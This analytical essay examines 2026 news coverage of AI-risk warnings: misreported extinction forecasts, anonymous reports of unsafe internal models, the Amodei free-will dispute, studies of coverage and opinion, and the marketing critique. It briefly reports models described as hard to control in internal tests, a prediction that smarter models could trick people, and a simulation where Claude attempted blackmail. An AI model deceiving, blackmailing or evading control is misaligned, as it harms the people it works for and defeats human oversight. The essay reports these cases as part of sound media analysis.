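The News International reports Coxon's warning about the end of the decade, then says Hubinger put the odds of "that outcome" at over 10%, but Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period. The mistake is easy to make because Hubinger's post began by saying Coxon was right. VandeHei and Allen came close to the same mistake in Axios when they wrote that three researchers had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade", although they quoted Hubinger accurately a few lines later. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises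 doubts about its safety message* does point out the difference in time periods.

The size of a risk depends heavily on the time window. Suppose the danger is the same every year and adds up to 10% over ten years. The risk by the end of 2029, about 3.3 years away, is then 1 − 0.9^0.33, or about 3.4%. Misreporting the forecast as 10% by that date therefore roughly triples the near-term risk. Conversely, a steady danger that reached 10% by the end of 2029 would reach about 27% after ten years.

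Hubinger's risk is unlikely to be the same every year. He fears superintelligence, not current models, so he may place most of the risk in the later years, or he may expect superintelligence in 2028 and place most of it soon after. He gave a number for only one period, and nobody else can convert it into a number for another. The period also affects how people will judge him later. If everyone is alive in January 2030, a reader of the garbled version may think the forecast has expired, when about two-thirds of its period will remain.

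Other changes were smaller. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten-year period but dropped the word "over". Hubinger had given a minimum, so his own estimate could have been 12% or 40%, but the headline turned it into a single estimate. If anything, that makes him sound less alarmed than he was. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included both "over" and "within next decade" in its headline.

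### Two dozen people without names

Anyone can read the original statement and post, but when sources are anonymous, readers can trace a warning back only as far as the first news report. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, in which Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She attributed this to more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates".

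Two dozen is a lot of sources for a story of this kind, but the description of them is loose. Mills attributed part of the report to people "inside and outside those companies", so the two dozen are not all employees. They are also a different group from the "many employees", whose number nobody outside can estimate. She quoted only one unnamed researcher directly about the danger, who said that if companies keep making models smarter until "they're actually smarter than us", the models will be able to trick people. That is a conditional prediction about future systems. The more startling claim, that existing models are "difficult, if not impossible" to control in internal tests, is Mills's paraphrase of what sources told her. Outsiders may not be able to check such claims.

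Mills included many qualifications. She wrote that internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

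The page's headline was "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release". The claim about safe release doesn't justify "ever", and people who think a problem is fixable presumably expect to release the models one day. In another Axios story the next morning, Mills wrote that "certain employees" considered models too powerful to ever release. "Certain employees" sounds like a smaller group than "many", and probably better describes the people who hold the stronger view.

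About five hours after Mills's report came out, the progressive news site Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). The full headline includes the phrase "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks. That phrase is in neither of Axios' two headlines, but it does appear lower on Raw Story's page, in a social media post by another progressive outlet. The story itself is more careful and stays fairly close to Mills's report, but where it mentions the insiders who would stop all training, it leaves out those who think the problem is fixable. It then adds reactions from politicians, including Senator Brian Schatz, who wrote that "the alarm is nearly universal", which goes well beyond anything Mills reported.

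TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) followed about an hour later. The celebrity news site was more cautious than Axios in one way, referring to "some" employees where Mills had written "many". But it left out both companies' replies and the insiders who thought the problem fixable. It also said the companies were "unable" to make the models safe enough, while Mills had said they were struggling to. Oddly, it concluded that "industry leaders are seriously concerned", even though it had just reported that several sources think top executives are out of touch with the risks.

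### One report on many sites

By that afternoon, Axios, Raw Story and TMZ had all published the story. Raw Story and TMZ both credited Axios, and neither mentioned any source of its own inside the companies. The evidence was still one reporter's conversations, though someone who found all three articles in a search might have thought each newsroom had confirmed the story itself.

Syndication has the same effect. A news agency such as the Associated Press writes a story once and sells it to many outlets, which publish it under their own logos. The agency's report on Coxon's resignation, by Kaitlyn Huamani (2026), ran in Fortune, and PBS published it as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both outlets are respected, and a reader who saw both versions might well feel surer than after seeing one. Fortune also has its own AI reporters,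 such as Nolan, so an outlet's name alone doesn't show whether its staff did any of the reporting.

CNN's story about *Pacing the Frontier* also appeared on the site of KQ2, another local station, with a byline for CNN's Hadas Gold. The KQ2 and ABC7 copies both run the words "cofounders" and "and" together in the same place. Scholars use shared errors like this to trace old manuscripts to a common original, and the method works just as well on news sites. Both copies also repeat a more serious error, the phrase "slow the pace".

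Original reporting can also be less independent than it looks. Mills interviewed Coxon in September and wrote both of the November reports. Other newspapers had their own sources, but much of what the public knew about the mood inside Anthropic that autumn came through one reporter's contacts.

### The argument about free will

On 25 November, the second of those reports, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), described a dispute over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The headline on the page was "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", but the first sentence is milder and refers to "some decision-making power". The phrase "free will" comes from the critics' prediction of where that would lead, so the headline describes one side's view in the other side's terms.

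It also isn't easy to tell whose view it was. Mills first called it "a common view inside Anthropic", but later wrote that "a consensus has developed among some employees", which may mean only that some employees agree with each other. Mills linked the view to Amodei mainly through his past remarks. Amodei had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Mills also noted that Amodei had said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

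Amodei replied the same day that he did not want people to surrender their free will and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it carry out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson said it had covered Anthropic's response at length. That seems exaggerated, because the company's reply takes up a single sentence.

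Both sides can be mostly right, because they were defending different claims. Amodei denied the headline, and nobody had produced a quotation in which he argued for giving up free will. Axios defended an article whose quotations were real, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. His distinction is easy to apply to cars and drugs but harder to apply to AI systems that decide how to share out an economy's resources. That looks a lot like governing, though he had raised it only as one possibility.

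Mills then covered the dispute itself for Axios, and the Lebanese site Ya Libnan reprinted her piece almost word for word as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). BNN Bloomberg ran a version from the news agency AFP as *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). Many people must have first heard of the idea from a denial of it. By then, a view Mills had attributed to some employees had become a claim about what Amodei personally wants.

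### Why the changes happen

The people who made these changes probably weren't trying to mislead anyone. In most newsrooms editors write the headlines, often quickly, and a headline has room for about a dozen words. Hedges are the easiest words to cut because the sentence still works without them. "If it ever becomes necessary" is five words long and makes the news sound less urgent. But lack of space isn't a complete excuse, as Stan's "a way to" shows. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* is accurate and about as long as the others, but it is rather dull, which matters to an editor who needs people to click.

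A story also has to be new, which is difficult when researchers have been giving similar warnings since 2023. Fortune counted several earlier exits and statements, then asked what made Coxon's different, a sensible question that it answered with specific facts about the response. Other writers used superlatives, as when VandeHei and Allen wrote that "unprecedented" would be "a gross understatement". Someone who follows the subject only through such stories will get the impression of a sudden break, but the record since 2023 looks more like a gradual build-up.

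Conflict attracts readers as well. The words "clash" and "push back" turned the free-will story into a fight between Anthropic and its rivals, but Castro thought the divide might be narrower in practice than the rhetoric suggested, since Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. Amodei encouraged the fight himself when he accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

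With a label, reporters don't have to explain who somebody is. Time described Hinton in 2023 as "widely acknowledged to be the 'godfather of AI'", and reporters have kept using the phrase for him since. Readers correctly gather from it that he is important. But headline writers also give the title to LeCun, who thinks talk of extinction is destructive, so the title isn't much of a reason to believe what someone says about AI's dangers. Reporters use "insiders" and "top scientists" in a similar way for groups, and readers have even less chance of checking who belongs to them.

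### What reporters add

The public would know much less without this coverage. The debate over withholding models was happening inside two companies whose staff have good reasons not to discuss it under their own names, but Mills got people to describe it. Kelsey Piper's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements had done something similar in 2024. The text of *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't indicate that OpenAI helped shape its wording. That became public because Altman was talking to reporters on Capitol Hill.

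Reporters also ask people who can judge the claims. Hall put the insiders' fears to security experts, and Nolan asked someone who had spoken to the signers what they wanted. Even VandeHei and Allen, despite their dramatic opening, told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". They explained that they took the warnings seriously because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months, so readers can see that reasoning and disagree with it.

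### Checking a headline against its source

A reader can catch most of the errors described here by comparing the news story with the original on five points: who is speaking, the number, the claim, the time window and the hedges. The original is usually a post, a letter or an essay, and a decent news story will quote it or link to it. If the source is anonymous, the original is the article from the outlet that first reported the warning.

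Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), a story on the site Auton AI News, attributes the 10% figure to Coxon. Coxon's thread does warn about the end of the decade, but the figure comes from Hubinger's post.

| | Chen's headline | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Jacob Coxon | Evan Hubinger |
| Number | 10% | More than 10% |
| Claim | AI kills us | AI kills all humans |
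| Time window | By 2030 | Within the next decade, so by September 2036 |
| Hedges | None | "I personally think" |

The headline keeps only the claim. The summary at the top of Chen's article gets the speaker, the number and the window right, so anyone who read past the headline would have been better informed. But it also quotes Hubinger as stating that Anthropic has "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", when he had written that the company did "not yet have a plan".

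## How does news coverage portray AI danger, and does it change what the public believes?

Chen's headline was wrong in almost every detail, but one headline is weak evidence of what most people read about AI. Several research teams have counted what appears in thousands of articles. Testing whether coverage changes anyone's mind requires experiments, because people who read alarming stories may already have been worried.

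### How much of the news is about danger

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles date from the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

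Their method relies on "semantic frames", which are standard types of situation with roles to fill. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes a Warning frame, with a speaker and a topic. A program labelled the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers compared how common each frame was before and after the launch. The Warning frame became about three times as common. The frame for risky situations, which doesn't require a writer to say who or what is in danger, became 1.87 times as common. The frame that does require it became only 1.39 times as common, so talk of danger apparently became vaguer as well as more frequent.

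Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. Working separately, they judged AI to be the source of the danger in 31% and 35% of the earlier sentences, and in 64% and 67.5% of the later ones. The share of sentences describing broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to about 30%.

These ratios make the change sound bigger than it was. Frames related to danger rose from 1.76% of all frames to 2.19%, and the share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Much of the new worry was about fraud and other everyday misuse. The study period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and, by one day, the extinction statement. Researchers were warning more often, and a count of warnings can't show whether journalists had become more alarmist or were just reporting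 what people said.

News coverage of AI rarely mentions existential risks. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find and sort the harms reported in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and election manipulation, while 7.24% mentioned existential risks, a category that included loss of control over AI. That 7.24% is about 3% of the 42,853 articles in the full collection.

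Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. That gap is too small to rely on, because about 15% of GPT-4o's labels were plainly wrong when the researchers compared them with human labels for 1,060 harms.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries and sorts harms more reliably. It reports that when American outlets wrote about unsafe AI, those on the right tended to mean extinction and loss of control, while those on the left tended to mean unreliable systems with guardrails that are easy to break. But Allaham and colleagues support this with examples instead of counts, and only about 460 of their 7,893 American articles came from outlets rated as right-wing. Right-wing outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more than left-wing ones did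 (36.1% of articles against 24.9%), but the two sides worried about different kinds of bias, and some of the right-wing examples were of chatbots skewed against conservatives.

Some coverage is openly dismissive. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how risk is assessed in public debate, criticizes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, the *Washington Post* called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the idea was closer to religion than research.

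None of these collections includes articles published after October 2024. Warnings from inside the companies were much more prominent in 2026, so extinction may well take up more of the news now.

### Who gets quoted

After ChatGPT came out, sentences that quoted somebody or mentioned a leader became more common, which Ryazanov and colleagues interpret as a bigger role for experts, executives and politicians. Earlier research they review suggests that coverage relied on a small group of experts. Brennen and colleagues studied 30 years of American and British coverage and found that the ten most cited AI scholars got 70% of the media space. Women made up 6% of the experts in their sample, and journalists favoured experts from industry over academics.

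A few journalists also write a large share of the stories. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman studied, which four outlets published over 11 years. He also wrote the *New York Times* story about Hinton leaving Google. Mills had a similar role at Axios in 2026. Someone who has followed AI news for years may feel they know what the whole field thinks after hearing mostly from a dozen or so people.

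### What a few headlines do

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups saw headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

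The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, about a sixteenth of the scale's range. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

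Reading about catastrophe did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed significance after correction. This is the study's best evidence that catastrophe coverage distracts from present harms, but the drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include the end of humanity, so many of them probably weren't picturing that literally.

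The experiments are fairly good evidence that reading a few headlines won't distract people from present harms. But editors, legislators and funders have limited space, time and money, and they could still be distracted in ways that a rating scale wouldn't measure. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

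### Longer warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as a system that "thinks" or "decides", changes what readers believe about it. Such wording made little or no difference among 815 Americans with no background in computing. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, the researchers gave 97 of these people seven or eight pages of warnings, taken from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, Metz's story about Hinton, and a study in which Anthropic's Claude model tried to blackmail an executive in a simulation.

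Among people who read the warnings, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, while those who read neutral texts became slightly more positive. Confidence in safety testing fell too, by 0.32 points.

Hou and colleagues found no clear change in how much people feared losing control of AI after reading the warnings. The average score fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07. But the questions asked afterward were different and made stronger claims, for example that humans may be unable to switch advanced AI off. Among people who read neutral texts instead, scores on the same questions fell further, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The warnings may therefore have increased fear of losing control, though Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison.

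The source of a warning may matter as much as its content, but neither of these studies varied the source. The warnings in Hou's study came from a nonprofit, a famous scientist and a company, and nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds. A better test would give several groups the same warning, attributed to a company head, an academic or a former employee, and show some of the groups a second expert who disagrees. This matters because Hinton and LeCun won the same prize for the same work but disagree about the danger, and a reader may come across only one of them in a given story.

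Worry also doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public better than warnings about extinction. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have experience with persuasion, but they also have a strategy to recommend.

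### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured people's views before and after they heard the argument in person. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are easier to align. The audience asked questions at the end.

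About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The average estimate rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer, although the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

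The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they were not typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who are already sympathetic may be easier to persuade, and the results can't show how a sceptical newcomer would react.

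There was also no control group that heard a different talk, so some of the shift could have come from thinking about a frightening subject for an hour, or from wanting to agree with the speaker, rather than from Soares's arguments. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who disliked the talk may have been the most likely to skip the second. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and someone whose mind had just changed might well have decided that they had known very little. Kestin was also the moderator and Soares the speaker, though they were open about most of these limits.

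Still, the pattern is plausible. Field's short passages barely changed the views of people trained in machine learning, and at Harvard the most knowledgeable people changed their views least. Newcomers have more to learn from a talk like this, but they are also less able to tell a good argument from a bad one, so their being persuaded isn't much evidence that the talk is correct.

### Concern over the years

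These studies measured opinions soon after people had read or heard something, and any change may have faded within a week. Polls follow opinion for longer but can't isolate a cause. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

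Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share of Americans who are concerned at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Concern has grown, as the title says, but nearly all the growth came between 2022 and 2023, and the two-point rise in the last year is small enough to be sampling error. Pew also reports that concern among young adults and worry about job losses are still rising.

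The jump came at about the same time as the increase in warnings that Ryazanov and colleagues measured. ChatGPT was also letting millions of people try the technology for themselves, and coverage of every kind was growing. An annual poll can't separate these possible causes. The warnings plausibly contributed, but the evidence is only a correlation. The experiments do show cause and effect, but only for small changes measured straight after reading.

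Concern then stayed flat for three years, through the letter on the right to warn and the call to prohibit superintelligence. If each new warning added to the public's unease, the figure should have kept rising. Perhaps most people who were inclined to worry already did, or perhaps useful experience with AI offset the bad news. Pew's latest survey came before the July statement and Coxon's resignation. Its question is about AI in daily life, so the answers can't show how many people fear extinction.

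### Calm experts and alarmed experts

AI experts are less worried than the public on most questions, though the warnings might suggest the opposite. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024.

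| McClain and colleagues' surveys | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that regulation will be too lax than too strict | 56% | About 60% |

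Experts had some concerns, as the last two rows show. They were also more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%).

The gap in optimism between experts and the public does not exist only because AI is a male-dominated field. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected AI to be good for the country, a slightly wider gap than for men and women combined. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%.

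In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Participants rated possible developments in AI on scales that were converted to run from −100 to +100. On average, the public rated risk at 34.7 and benefit at −5.2, while the experts rated risk at 19.3 and benefit at 15.3. The experts also gave less weight to risk, with benefits counting about three times as much as risks in their overall judgements of AI, compared with twice as much in the public's.

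The public also thought "AI will destroy humanity" was more likely than the experts did. But each person rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so only about 25 experts would have rated that one. The experts were a convenience sample, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts.

Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people calmer about it. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI riskier. Experts' careers also depend on AI's success, so their optimism deserves the same skepticism as a company leader's warning.

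Part of the contradiction between calm experts and alarming headlines comes from the survey questions. Pew asked mostly about everyday AI and the next 20 years, and someone can look forward to better medicine while fearing superintelligence. Amodei and Altman, for example, signed the extinction statement and run companies that sell AI. "Expert" also covers a wide range of people. Pew drew its experts from presenters at conferences on business, policy and ethics as well as research, so many had probably never trained a large model. In Field's survey, safety researchers were far more worried than the other experts.

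Journalists' choice of whom to quote probably explains much of the rest. If 15% of Pew's experts were more concerned than excited, that is about 150 people, and a reporter writing about AI danger needs only two or three. Readers would then get the wrong idea of what most experts think, even if every quotation were accurate and every speaker eminent. The majority isn't necessarily right, though, since the people closest to the newest models may know things that a conference presenter doesn't. Pew also surveyed its experts almost two years before the events of summer 2026, and some of them have probably changed their minds since.

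## Are warnings from AI companies a form of marketing?

Many critics say insiders sound the alarm because fear is good for business. Some say a company that calls its product dangerous is really telling customers and investors that it is powerful. Others say talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as plagiarism and heavy water use. The most popular accusation, according to Alexander, is that frightened governments will pass rules that only a few big, well-connected companies can satisfy. This would be regulatory capture, in which the rules for an industry end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain.

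Each version requires the warnings to mislead a different group: customers and investors in the first, the public in the second and legislators in the third. Evidence for one version therefore does little to support the others.

### Where "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay. He defined it as criticism "that both feeds and feeds on hype". He mainly criticized outsiders, such as academics and journalists, who believe a company's boasts about its product but predict that the product will ruin the world rather than save it. Such critics get an exciting subject while repeating the company's boasts for free. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to warnings of AI doom.

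By 2026 people were using "criti-hype" to mean something else. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that companies use to promote their own technology. The critics Vinsel described were gullible, because they repeated claims they hadn't checked. A chief executive who exaggerates the danger of his own model has seen the test results, so he is either fooling himself or trying to fool everyone else. Accusing him of that is more serious than calling a critic gullible, and it needs separate evidence.

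### The case in 2026

The accusation drew its force from two very large stock-market listings, Anthropic's and one that OpenAI was reportedly planning. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The best-known versions of the accusation appeared in September and October, while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

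Coxon wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He argued that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He joked that an AI able to do that could surely handle some work emails. He thought the warnings were part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

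Richard Seymour made a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and added that the fantasy of extinction distracts from real damage. In his view, people who think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone use that risk to justify building it, because they believe that worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said.

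Marx (2026) came closest to alleging a deliberate scheme, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, an article whose full headline gives money as the motive. Marx argued that stories of rogue agents bring press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

Serazio and Seymour's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. They think the belief is profitable, which could be true even if people hold it sincerely.

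### Alexander's reply

In October, Alexander called the accusation a conspiracy theory and said every version of it was "clearly false". He gave three reasons, which are better answers to Marx than to Serazio or Seymour.

Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites the 2024 survey of conference researchers, who were mostly academics, along with Hinton and Bengio, who he says were not affiliated with a major AI company. This is true of Bengio, but Hinton worked at Google until the spring when he began to speak out. Alexander also lists people who quit, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon. They no longer had most of the financial motive, but they could still have picked up their concern at work.

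A list of names can't easily show that unaffiliated people are "just as concerned", since one could also list unaffiliated people who are not concerned, such as Jordan. Field's survey helps a little, because academics were slightly less likely than industry researchers to call catastrophic risks overstated, though fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry. So people clearly don't need to work at an AI company to be frightened of AI. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, though they can still profit from it.

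Alexander's second reason is that the leaders held these views before they had companies. His main evidence is a 62-page transcript, dated 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discuss strategy for reducing the risk from AI. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a July 2017 podcast, when he worked on safety at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and he hoped that they could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Amodei's 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown looks very much like a later version of the same plan.

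This record makes it hard to believe that Amodei made up his concern to sell shares in 2026. The same is true of Altman, who called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI was announced. But taking part in a strategy discussion doesn't show how likely a catastrophe seemed to Amodei in 2013. A long-held belief can also be useful in business. Fear of what Google might do with AI was part of the argument for founding OpenAI, as Seymour points out, so the belief that AI is dangerous has helped raise money for about as long as these companies have existed.

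The third reason is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Events in June 2026 give this some support, since a government may well treat a model as a weapon if the company that makes it keeps describing it as one. That month, the US government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes' notice before ordering its two newest models offline under export controls. 新智元's *Anthropic安全叙事崩盘，内部员工慌了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary published about a week later, describes employees wondering whether their stock would be worthless overnight. It calls fear Anthropic's best marketing, but argues that this marketing had backfired.

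The commentary's claim that the warnings led to the order is an inference, though a reasonable one. If they did, Anthropic temporarily lost sales of its best products as a result. But five months later the company completed the largest share sale on record. A risky strategy isn't necessarily a dumb one, and anyone who did plan this one would probably be pleased with the result.

### Does danger sell?

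If warnings of danger helped sell AI to customers, we would expect to see them in advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The adverts he describes invite people to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. The companies apparently prefer to sound helpful in their advertising. In his joke about work emails, Serazio also assumes that a business would trust its correspondence to a system that might escape its makers' control, which is not obvious.

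Warnings about some dangers can also advertise a product. According to the Chinese commentary, a research team used Anthropic's Mythos model to break, within days, hardware defences that Apple had spent five years and billions of dollars building. That is alarming, but it also makes the model attractive to anyone who buys security software. The accusation of marketing is therefore more plausible for warnings about particular abilities that customers can use, such as hacking, than for the warnings about extinction that made headlines in September.

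Companies address a separate audience, investors, in a prospectus, the document they must publish before selling shares to the public. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The section includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills called these the wildest risk factors in history, which at first seems to support Serazio.

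But companies list risks mainly because the law requires it and because a risk they have disclosed is harder to sue over. Companies that don't fear extinction write long lists too. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words for its list. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) closely read the parts of the filing that he considered relevant and found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down quite a lot. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

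Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because she compared the filing with other companies' filings and he compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing's phrase "could pose" is much milder. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it contained little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

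If AI companies used warnings of extinction to attract investors, those warnings should be most prominent in a prospectus. Mowshowitz reports that the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus instead centers on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without this. The company presented the technology's power to investors as an opportunity and played down the danger. A defender of the marketing theory could reply that investors had already read Amodei's essays. That is possible, but this reply makes the theory harder to test.

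### How investors reacted

Investors don't seem to mind the warnings. Two days after Coxon resigned, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) called the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a strong first day of trading even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows.

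On 24 November, after Axios reported that staff thought some models too dangerous to release, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) warned that models held back for safety earn nothing. Six days later Anthropic announced a delay, and the shares rose, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. (The headline says release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, says that the company was delaying training, by at least six weeks.)

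None of this shows that warnings raise a company's share price. Anthropic had no public share price in September, so nobody can look up how investors reacted to Coxon's thread or Amodei's essay. The company's revenue had grown by 45% in three months, which is reason enough to want its shares. A rise on the day of an announcement may also have had other causes. But the evidence does count against the view that warning people about your product is obviously ruinous.

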